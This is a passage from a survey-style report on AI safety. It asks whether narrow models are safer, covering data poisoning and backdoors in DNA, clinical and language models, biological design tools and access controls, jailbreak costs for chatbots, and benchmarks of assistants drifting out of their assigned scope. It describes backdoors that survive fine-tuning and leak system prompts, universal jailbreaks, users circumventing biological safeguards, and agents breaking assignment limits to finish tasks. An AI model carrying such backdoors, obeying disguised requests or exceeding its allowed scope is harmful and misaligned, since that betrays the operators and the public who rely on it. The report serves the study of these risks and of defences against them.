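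Koilakos and colleagues trained two DNA models, with 100 million and 800 million parameters, and tried three triggers on each. In five of the six combinations, the poisoned model learned to continue the trigger with a fixed, useless sequence while handling other DNA normally. The attack had no effect until about 0.35% of the training samples were poisoned, and its effect was almost complete by about 1%. The sixth combination failed because the trigger ended in a fragment so common in real DNA that genuine examples outweighed the planted ones.

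Those shares are hundreds of times larger than the ones in Souly and colleagues' study, but they do not show that DNA models are harder to poison. In the DNA experiment, the researchers increased the poison as training went on and tested the model at intervals, so the number of poisoned samples and their share rose together, and the results can't show which mattered.

In another test, Koilakos and colleagues left the DNA model unchanged and corrupted the labels used to train a small classifier on top of it. The classifier predicts whether variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to cancer risk, are harmful. Its score for one region of the gene fell from 0.849 to 0.415, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, while its performance on a second region stayed largely intact. The classifier was vulnerable to bad labels even though its base model was clean and its medical task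 was precisely defined.

Small text classifiers have fared no better without a defence. *SCOUT* (2025) reports that the trigger produced the planted behaviour 95% to 100% of the time in three medical text classifiers, which were still about 90% accurate on ordinary text. Its proposed defence reduced the attack's success rate to between 25% and 44%. That is a large improvement, but a hospital could hardly accept a classifier that an attacker can still control at least a quarter of the time when the trigger is present.

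### Inherited backdoors

Many specialised models are built on existing ones. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that clinical researchers often adapt a shared public model because training a large one is expensive. A hospital's fine-tuning data may be small, private and carefully checked, but the base model has already learned from data the hospital never saw. Vassilev and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from such a model, and newer experiments give an idea of how often one survives.

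*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model with a planted backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject. The fine-tuned model still revealed its prompt about 40% of the time when the trigger was present. It sorted ordinary articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor.

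How well backdoors survive fine-tuning varies widely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a backdoor designed to last still worked 67% of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. When the researchers froze some of the parameters, a technique developers use to keep a model from losing earlier skills, the backdoor survived completely. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports similar variation in models that control robots. Some backdoors survived the user's fine-tuning on clean data, but one kind was largely erased and afterwards worked only about 11% of the time on average.

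Most of these researchers were trying to make their backdoors last, so their results show what a capable attacker might achieve, not how many public models are compromised. They also show that fine-tuning on clean data is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. The supplier of a base model might not even need to poison the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a language model's parameters, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

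The hospital's appointments assistant inherits any backdoor in the general model it was built on. The X-ray classifier has no base model to inherit one from, because the engineers trained it from scratch. If they had started from a public image model to save money, a backdoor in that model could have made the classifier miss pneumonia, but could not have made it reveal a system prompt or send a command to another computer.

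## Does a narrow domain limit what a misuser can get?

A misuser, unlike a poisoner, wants the model to work, but most narrow models produce little that a misuser can use. The pneumonia scores from the hospital's X-ray classifier, for example, can't help anyone commit fraud or carry out a cyberattack. The harder cases are fields where a good model's ordinary output can be dangerous. Biology is the clearest example, and researchers have studied both the narrow models in that field and the general chatbots that cover the same subject.

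### What biological design tools do

Proteins carry out most of the work in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Developers train biological design tools on records of proteins, genomes and other molecules, much as they train language models on text. The trained tool predicts a molecule's properties or generates a new molecule.

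Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, describes some typical tasks. Some models propose proteins that will attach to a chosen site on another protein, while others propose small molecules that could become drugs. Others estimate from a virus's genetic sequence how easily it spreads or whether it resists drugs. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and universities build the vast majority. Even the largest biology training runs used about a hundredth of the computation needed to train a leading chatbot.

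The same prediction can be used to protect people or to harm them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is, which could help vaccine developers but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) cites a 2022 demonstration that an AI drug-discovery tool could also propose plausible toxic chemicals.

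Such a tool has few entry points, but the harm that one of them allows may be very large.

### More people, or worse harm

Sandbrink coined the term "biological design tool" to distinguish these models from chatbots, because he expected the two to change the risk in different ways. A chatbot makes existing knowledge easier to use. Unlike a search engine, it can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level, and point out problems the beginner didn't know to ask about. It may therefore help more people cause harm that experts could already cause. A design tool mainly helps experts, and it may let them make something more harmful than anyone could have made without it.

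The two effects can multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people can now cause a disaster of size 10. If chatbots increase the number of people tenfold and design tools increase the size of the worst disaster tenfold, 10,000 people could cause a disaster of size 100.

| | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | 1,000 people × 10 = 10,000 | 10,000 people × 10 = 100,000 |
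| With design tools | 1,000 people × 100 = 100,000 | 10,000 people × 100 = 1,000,000 |

Either change alone multiplies the total by 10, and both together multiply it by 100. This calculation is crude, since very few people want to cause such a disaster. But Sandbrink points out that AI might also affect how many try, because more groups attempt a task that looks easier.

On this account, narrowness does protect against misuse by beginners. A tool that takes in molecular data and returns molecular data cannot teach them biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced general models, lists in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) what a user often has to know already: which tool suits the job, how to prepare its inputs, how to run it from a command line, and what the technical output means. Nobody designed these requirements as a safeguard,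 and they protect only while nothing else supplies the missing skills.

Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023, and his division has become less tidy since, because a broad model is no longer necessarily shallow. The British government's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that general models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some questions in biology and chemistry, and were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the leading general models are still improving at biology even when testers count every refusal against their scores. Answering questions about proteins is a different skill from designing them, but Sandbrink thought that language models might eventually outdo the specialised tools at design.

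### What the tools could not yet do

The most careful public assessment of the tools' limits is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a U.S. National Academies committee. It concludes that how much AI adds to what a malicious person could already do depends on how complicated the biology is.

| Task | What the committee found in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing simple molecules, including toxins | Existing tools could do it, but the harm would probably stay local |
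| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools might predict some specific features, but data were too scarce and the biology too intricate for more |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No tool could do it, and the committee knew of no data that would train one |

The committee also stressed that a design is only information. Someone still has to make the molecule or organism and test whether it works, and the tools do little to remove that obstacle, though automated laboratories might later.

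These limits come mainly from data. AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins because biologists had spent decades measuring about 200,000 of them and putting the results in one public database. No comparable collection links the genes of viruses to the severity of the diseases they cause. The National Academies therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for new datasets and test the models they make possible. If such a collection appeared, for example, evaluators would check whether a model trained on it could predict severity. So a biological tool may be harmless because its developers lack the right data, and a new database could make it dangerous without broadening its domain.

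The National Academies committee's finding that no available tool could design a virus from scratch already needs qualifying. Zakaria reported in January 2026 that researchers had used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and had then made working viruses from them. But these viruses do not infect people, and the demonstration does not show that a tool can predict how a human virus would spread or how sick it would make people. The committee considered the inability to make such predictions the main gap.

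Progress since then looks gradual. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, described the advances in biological tools between March and May as steady and incremental. It considered the policy changes that spring more consequential, but added that AI agents that write software had made computational biology easier to enter. In November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) still emphasised that people must make and test a design before anyone knows whether it has practical value or poses a danger.

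### Which tools cause concern

The figure of 13 high-concern tools out of 57 comes from the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers first found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. They judged that 367 of these might have capabilities at the leading edge of their field.

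The researchers picked 57 of those tools to cover different tasks, types of model and capabilities that a misuser might want. The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They scored each tool on its capabilities for misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
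|---|---|---|
| Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

The researchers deliberately selected advanced tools, so the 23% is not an estimate for biological tools in general. Even in this group, half needed no immediate action. A rule that treated every biology model as dangerous would therefore burden many harmless projects. This is a point in favour of narrow models, because an assessor can look at a tool's one job and often clear it.

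Zakaria reports that over 60% of the tools in the top row are open source, which means at least eight of the 13. Availability counted towards the score, so the index would tend to rank an open tool higher than an identical closed one, and some of that 60% may reflect the method. Even so, the open tools would be hard to control now, because copies are already on other people's computers.

Outsiders cannot check the individual ratings. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. Publishing the names would have shown misusers which tools to look for. The 57 tools came from developers in 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so the ratings also age quickly. RAND is building an observatory that will keep assessing new tools and share the detailed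 results only with governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models, though RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

### Safeguards on the tools

Very few developers of biological models report any protection against misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 3.2% of the models in its survey, or about 38 of 1,196, and documented risk assessments before release for 2.5%. These figures overstate how well protected the narrow tools are, because the survey includes the leading general models, 95% of which had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. An earlier survey of more than 360 models, described in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards on fewer than 3%, although the most capable tools tended to have more.

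The true number of tools with safeguards may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers, and its researchers checked by hand only 72 especially notable models and the entries that listed a safeguard. The survey would miss a developer who restricted access without mentioning it in the paper. Carter and Butchello also stress that many of the tools need no safeguard. A count of the high-risk tools that lack protection would be more worrying, but Epoch AI releases its detailed safeguard data only on request, for security reasons.

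The few safeguards on biology models differ from those on chatbots. Nearly all the protected general models filter what users ask or what the model answers. Only 6% of the roughly 17 protected biology models do this, or about one model. About 65% were trained further to make them safer, and 35% were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences. Epoch AI did not test whether any of these safeguards work. It warns that someone who has a model's parameters may be able to restore a missing ability by fine-tuning.

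Developers of biological models also tend to share their work. In the survey, 58% published the code that runs their model, 46% the training data and 23% the trained parameters. Only 3.8% offered the model solely through an API, which lets users send requests to the developer's servers. Carter and Butchello note that even without the parameters, a competent user with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, which costs far less for a small biological model than for a leading chatbot.

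### Safeguards on chatbots

General chatbots have more safeguards, but the quality of those safeguards varies greatly. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a "universal jailbreak" with the same software (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology, chemistry or hacking.

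| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all the fields tested; $24 for hacking alone |

A misuser can choose among the models, so the cost of misusing the cheapest one matters more than the average cost. At that price, a determined person refused by the two well-defended models can switch to a weaker competitor. The results for those two models are still encouraging, because they show that a model can know a great deal of biology and be expensive to misuse. FAR.AI attributes the difference to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and says developers could close every gap it found with existing methods.

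The dollar figures measure how hard it is to get an answer, not how much the answer would help someone cause harm. They are also for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. FAR.AI held some attacks back and does not treat passing as certification that a model is secure. People do get past the safeguards of strong developers. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that users had circumvented its biological safeguards. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm.

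That incident also illustrates the opposite problem, that most people who ask a chatbot about dangerous biology have good reasons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test that scores models both on refusing hazardous requests and on answering legitimate ones.

A narrow domain is therefore less of a safety advantage than advocates of narrow models might expect. A general model can help with many more kinds of harm, but its developers can monitor how people use it and repair its safeguards, at least while it runs on their own servers. Biological tools can help with fewer kinds of harm, but most have no safeguards to repair.

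### Why a design tool cannot simply refuse

A design tool has no conversation in which to refuse a request or find evidence of the user's intent. People explain themselves to a chatbot, and a safety filter can examine even a false explanation. A protein design tool may receive only a description of a molecule, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could submit the same file, and the tool would have no grounds for treating them differently.

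The tool could refuse whenever its output looked dangerous, whatever the user's purpose, but that requires predicting what the output does. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters, output screening and similar restrictions fail in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict the function of a new protein. A filter can compare a design with known hazards, but a design tool is meant to produce things that are not yet known.

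Dangerous output is easier to filter from a chatbot than from a protein-design model. People can read a page of text and judge whether it contains dangerous advice, and developers can train a filter on thousands of those judgements. Judging whether a new protein is dangerous may take a laboratory experiment. A narrow task is usually easier to specify, as advocates of specialised models argue, but a specification such as "propose a protein that attaches here" can be clear without requiring the protein to be safe.

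### Checking the user, the input and the order

Since the tool cannot judge the purpose of a request, most proposals bring in information from elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues propose a three-tier framework based on banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to know who their customers are. The framework moves the main check from the content of a request to the person making it.

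Carter and Butchello develop a similar idea, managed access, in more detail. They propose sorting biological tools into four levels of risk. Developers could release the lowest-risk tools to everyone, including their code, data and parameters. At higher levels, users would have to show that they were legitimate, and the evidence required would increase with the risk.

The framework also distinguishes using a tool from possessing it. An API user can get results while the developer keeps the parameters, records the use and leaves any guardrails in place. Carter and Butchello would therefore accept weaker proof of legitimacy from API users than from people who want to download the model. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version of it through the company's servers, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download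 the parameters.

Hosting powerful tools for legitimate users could give more scientists access to them, because the scientists wouldn't have to pay to run the tools themselves. But somebody has to decide who counts as legitimate. Requiring a university email address would be easy to enforce but would exclude capable researchers who work elsewhere. Carter and Butchello ask developers to choose criteria that researchers in varied circumstances can meet. They also want funders to pay for hosting, because a university laboratory may not be able to afford it once its grant ends.

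Larger organisations have started to adopt the approach. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform of AI tools and data, and is working with RAND to identify how people might misuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for trusted users of their life-science products, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science, according to Yassif, Teran and Palmer in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*.

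Yassif and colleagues describe a different safeguard, which NTI developed for tools that design proteins to attach to other proteins. The user of such a tool has to enter a target, the protein that the new one should attach to. NTI's method checks the target before the tool designs anything. It uses a protein language model, which turns each protein into a long list of numbers so that proteins with similar functions tend to get similar lists. This lets the method flag targets that resemble those in a database of proteins of concern.

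The advantage of screening the target is that it is usually a protein biologists have already studied, whereas the design is new and may resemble nothing in nature. The tool's narrowness also helps because its requests, unlike a general chatbot's, all have the same form, so the screen can always check the same part.

Yassif and colleagues call the method a very early proof of concept, and it covers only this one type of tool. It also cannot distinguish good purposes from bad ones, because drug developers want to target many of the proteins that matter most to health. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a tool receives 100,000 requests, 10 of them malicious, and that the screen catches 9 of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,009 requests, more than 99% of them innocent. Refusing them all would obstruct a lot of medicine. Checking who sent them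 is more practical, and Yassif and colleagues expect the screen to work best alongside programmes for trusted users.

If a developer publishes the whole model, users can bypass both safeguards by running it without the identity check and removing the screen. The safeguards are therefore better suited to the next generation of tools than to the open ones already in the top band of the Global Risk Index.

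Most people who want to turn a genetic design into a physical molecule order the DNA from a company, and many companies screen the orders, however the customer obtained the design. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI-designed sequences could get past this screening, which prompted developers to update the detection methods. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that design tools attach a signed record of how the user made a design, which the DNA company could use to infer what the customer intended. That would supply some of the missing context, though only from tools whose makers agreed to take part.

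### When an agent operates the tool

These comparisons all treat the chatbot and the design tool as separate products. A general model working as an agent can now choose a biological tool, run it and interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the combination may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone, so testing each separately can miss them.

An agent would only need to supply the skills a beginner lacks, without making any scientific discovery. The Forum also expects agents to help experts by coordinating several tools and improving a design over many rounds. Agents might write new narrow tools for people who could not have built them, or help users recreate functions that a developer had restricted.

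The evidence for this is still early. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that the agents could begin to select and operate the tools. Lee and colleagues conclude that this could make expertise less of a barrier, and call for tests of whether agents can produce good designs, which is much harder. The Forum's own brief describes its concerns as preliminary.

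If the concern is right, the safety of a narrow tool depends partly on the general model that operates it. A beginner who needs an agent to run a design tool can get only as far as the agent allows, so a well-defended chatbot protects tools that have no safeguards of their own. FAR.AI's results suggest that this protection would be uneven. But the Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into the tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent may ignore or disable them.

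The Forum proposes access restrictions and extra authorisation for the riskier work, logs of what the agent does, and human review. It also wants developers to monitor agents differently from chatbots. A chatbot filter checks one request and one answer, but the warning signs in an agent's work may be scattered across many small steps that each look like ordinary research.

### Which rules apply

Laws and policies written for general-purpose AI mostly don't cover specialised biological tools. Peppin and colleagues (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act mentions biological risk among the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins would not obviously count as general-purpose, however useful it might be to a misuser. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complained that the Act is stricter with some specialised models than with general ones, but in biology the reverse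 seems true. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

An American executive order, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Peppin and colleagues recount. Such a threshold may be a poor guide anyway, because Epoch AI finds that data limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does, perhaps especially where misuse is concerned.

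The United States still has no federal law that broadly regulates AI in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service. A July 2026 policy on high-risk research applies when scientists plan to make or modify a dangerous organism that they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing design software, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August RAND report that proposes going further by protecting the tools and datasets themselves, even though they also contribute to medical advances.

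The White House chose to control a later step, the purchase of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. Its policy of November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy both from certified suppliers that check the customer and the order. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools. The requirement doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding. Earlier in the year, a group of scientists, biotechnology firms and AI companies had asked Congress to make screening mandatory by law.

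## Does a general model stay inside one job when told or trained to?

A protein design tool can't write a poem, however cleverly someone asks. Most assistants sold for one job don't have this limit, because they are general models that a company has told or trained to stick to that job. How much safer the restriction makes them depends on how reliably they follow it.

In January 2024, London musician Ashley Beauchamp was trying to trace a parcel, but the delivery company DPD's chatbot failed to connect him with a person. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about how useless it was, and it provided both. It also swore at his request, despite having said it wasn't allowed to. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

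Companies' chatbots have continued to answer questions outside their jobs. According to The Information, a technology news site, someone got the chatbot on the clothing company Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up whose software ran the chatbot, apologised to Gap. A reporter at The Information then asked a chatbot from the AI search company Glean how much vodka to buy for a party. It recommended two or three bottles and gave medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. In March 2026 the restaurant chain Chipotle had to restrict a customer-service agent that was answering coding questions, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

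Most of these cases were harmless. CX Foundation calls Chipotle's case a minor embarrassment, but notes that the company risked paying for the computation whenever strangers used its agent as a free general chatbot. It reserves the word "serious" for mistakes about prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Air Canada's chatbot made such a mistake when it promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. The airline argued in a small claims court that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost that argument. Keeping the chatbot on topic would not have helped, because it was already discussing air fares.

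*AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* (Olson, 2025) describes companies that are dropping chatbots because an open text box lets users take the bot off topic despite its guardrails.

### Twenty-one assistants with one job each

Anecdotes can't show how often a restriction fails. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured it by writing system prompts for 21 assistants, with jobs such as scheduling medical appointments, helping bank customers and answering questions about human resources. Each prompt set out what the assistant should do and what it must refuse. It also contained rules against prompt injection, a stock reply for requests outside the job, and examples of good answers and refusals. The researchers gave these prompts to 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and asked three kinds of question:

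- **On-topic questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant, and the researchers kept only those that three people agreed were within its job.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, the same for every assistant.
- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A language model rewrote each exam question to look like part of the assistant's job without changing what it asked. A second model judged that the content had stayed the same about 98.6% of the time.

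On average, the models failed to recognise 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and 70.72% of the disguised ones. The 12.24% figure fits the larger models best. Across the twelve models in the main English results, a large and a small one from each of six families, the averages are about 30% and 74%.

Refusing everything would be an easy way to stay on topic, so Lei and colleagues combine refusals and acceptances in one score, the harmonic mean:

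score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of on-topic questions the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. An assistant that refused everything would score 0, whereas an ordinary average of A and R would give it 50. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model accepted 73.14% of on-topic questions, and it refused 99.91% of plain off-topic questions and 76.44% of disguised ones. R is therefore 88.18, and the score is 2 × 73.14 × 88.18 / (73.14 + 88.18) = 79.96.

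That was the best score among the twelve models, but if a hospital used this model for appointments, it might still refuse a quarter of the patient requests it was supposed to handle.

| Model | Accepted on-topic (%) | Refused plain off-topic (%) | Refused disguised off-topic (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
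| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

The larger model scored higher in English in all six open families, but size helps only up to a point. A Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 79.3, slightly more than the one with 235 billion, while one with 1.7 billion scored 17.4. Letting a model reason before it answered lowered the scores of five of the seven Qwen-3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 71.6 to 34.2. Lei and colleagues suspect that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a disguised request. This does not explain why the other two models improved, one of them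 from 65.1 to 88.6.

The best closed models, which companies offer only through their own servers, did far better. Their results show that a system prompt can make a model refuse most requests of this kind. But an operator may well choose a smaller, cheaper model for customer service, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused fewer than one in twelve of the plain off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues also regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient. They rewrote a request further and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's job.

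In the human-resources role, Llama-3.3 at first refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 68.9% of disguised ones. After it answered one disguised question, those rates dropped to 53.0% and 2.8% for the next question in the conversation. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the role. Across all 21 jobs, the same model refused only 4.2% of disguised questions, so an operator can't assume that a model that keeps to one job will keep to another.

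Lei and colleagues found that adding a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message helps some models. It raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.9 to 95.0, with hardly any loss of on-topic answers. But with the same reminder, Google's Gemma-3 (27 billion parameters) accepted only 37% of on-topic questions, down from 74%, and its score fell by almost 13 points. Mistral's model improved in English but accepted only 30% of on-topic questions in Chinese. Having the model restate the request in its simplest form before responding, in place of the reminder, raised Llama-3.3's score by 23 points and lowered Gemma-3's by 6. GPT-5 gained about 3 points from either method. The researchers measured these gains on the same kind of disguised question as before, so an attacker who knew about the reminder might do better.

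The exam questions were harmless, but Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers them has lost control of its boundaries and may fail in more serious ways. That slightly overstates the risk, because a model's safety training is separate from the operator's system prompt. A scheduling assistant that solves a physics problem may still refuse to help with a weapon. The results do show that users can easily get many models to leave a role set by a system prompt.

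### Forbidden requests close to the job

A model has a fair chance of recognising that a physics question is off-topic for an appointment-booking assistant. Customers are more likely to ask for something close to the assistant's job that the company doesn't want it to provide. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with eight invented organisations. For example, a car maker's chatbot was allowed to quote crash-test results but not to mention competitors. A healthcare provider's chatbot was allowed to give clinic locations and book appointments, but not to diagnose illnesses or advise on doses.

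The seven models in the main results correctly handled at least 97% of the plain permitted requests. They correctly refused 13% to 40% of the plain forbidden requests, and 3% to 20% of the forbidden requests that the researchers had disguised. In the healthcare role, GPT-5 correctly refused one of 60 plain forbidden requests and none of 343 disguised ones.

Two of these models refused far more often in *OffTopicEval*. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of plain off-topic exam questions in that test but only 27% of plain forbidden requests in *Compass*, and GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98% to 13%. The tests use different prompts and scoring, and *Compass* counts a response as correct only if the chatbot declines to give a substantive answer and breaks none of the company's other rules. But the main reason for the gap is probably that the forbidden requests in *Compass* resemble the permitted ones.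 The hospital's appointments assistant has the same problem, because its most important restriction is not to give medical advice, and its users are already talking to it about their health.

Some requests are only partly permitted. A patient might ask to move an appointment and also ask whether to stop taking a medicine beforehand. The assistant should move the appointment and decline to answer the medical question. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in 30 simulated companies on requests that each involved several company policies. The models handled 33.1% of these requests wrongly.

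Newer, more capable models may not solve the problem. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests eight models as agents on 30 tasks and measures how often they stay within the limits of an assignment when breaking those limits would help them finish it. The rates ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%, and some of the most capable models did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on staying within limits, but only 10 points higher on capability. These limits concern what an agent does, not what it talks about, so the figures aren't comparable with those for chatbots. They do suggest that operators should test for capability and adherence to limits separately.

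### Training a model to refuse

If instructions are unreliable, a developer can train the restriction into the model. At IBM, Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), mostly using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to perform some tasks and refuse others, then tested it on kinds of off-topic requests that had not appeared in training.

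The table shows one of the experiments. The model was supposed to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review is positive. The requests it was trained to refuse were all mathematics problems and programming exercises.

| Method | What the developer does | Refused maths and programs | Refused other off-topic requests | Wrongly refused permitted tasks |
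|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to refuse everything else | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Simple fine-tuning | Trains it on correct answers and refusals | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Preference training | Trains it to prefer the right response of a pair | 100% | 54% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts its internal activity on off-topic requests | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | Applies both in turn | 100% | 54% | 7% |
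| Probe | Adds a small classifier that reads its internal activity | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Simple fine-tuning taught the model to refuse mathematics and programming, but it was no better than the system prompt at getting the model to refuse other out-of-scope requests, and possibly worse. The model had apparently learned to recognize those two subjects rather than the limits of its job. When Yunis and colleagues trained models on refusals from many different subjects, simple fine-tuning became the best method overall and also made models better at the permitted tasks. Varied examples are usually easy to collect, and as few as 128 were often enough for most methods, so the researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe.

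Circuit breakers, which were first developed to block dangerous answers, work better when the training examples lack variety. They push the model's internal activity on an off-topic request as far as possible from its normal state, so the model can no longer produce a sensible reply. One model, asked for a letter to its younger self, just repeated the word "TV". An operator would have to catch such output and replace it with a polite refusal. Circuit breakers are also harder to set up, because small changes in the length of training can greatly alter the result.

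Yunis and colleagues then tried seven kinds of attack on one of the models, letting the attacker change only the user's message. The system prompt and simple fine-tuning held up poorly. Circuit breakers did better, alone or after fine-tuning, and so did the probe, although it again rejected permitted requests. In the models' internal activity, the researchers found that fine-tuning had changed only how the model processed the end of a request, while circuit breakers had changed how it processed the whole request. They suggest that this broader change may leave an attacker fewer gaps. They concluded that no method was close to perfect, and none provides a certificate, a mathematical bound that holds for every input.

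### Checking requests from outside and inside

Another option is to screen requests with a filter. *Fence* (2026) describes a way to train small filters on a company's own definition of what is off-topic. A filter with about a billion parameters scored 0.66 at detecting off-topic requests, compared with 0.44 for the same model without this training and 0.45 for GPT-5.2, a far larger general model. The test included only 46 off-topic requests. The trained filter was better at detecting prompt injections, scoring 0.92, possibly because injections tend to resemble one another, while an off-topic request can be about anything.

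In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) try to detect off-topic requests from the general model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity in each of the model's successive processing layers into thousands of features, many of which match ideas people can recognise, such as company takeovers. They record the ten strongest features in each layer. Then, using only on-topic examples, they count how often each feature in one layer is followed by each feature in the next.

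A new text gets a high score if its features follow one another in unusual ways:

score = average of −log p(next feature | feature)

If one feature follows another half the time in on-topic text, that pair contributes −log 0.5 = 0.69 to the average, while a pair that occurs one time in 1,000 contributes 6.9. The operator can look up which features made a text seem unusual, and doesn't need off-topic examples or have to retrain the general model.

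Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with an existing method that also needs a copy of the model fine-tuned on the permitted topic. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the table gives the chance that a random off-topic text scores higher than a random on-topic one. Guessing would give 0.5.

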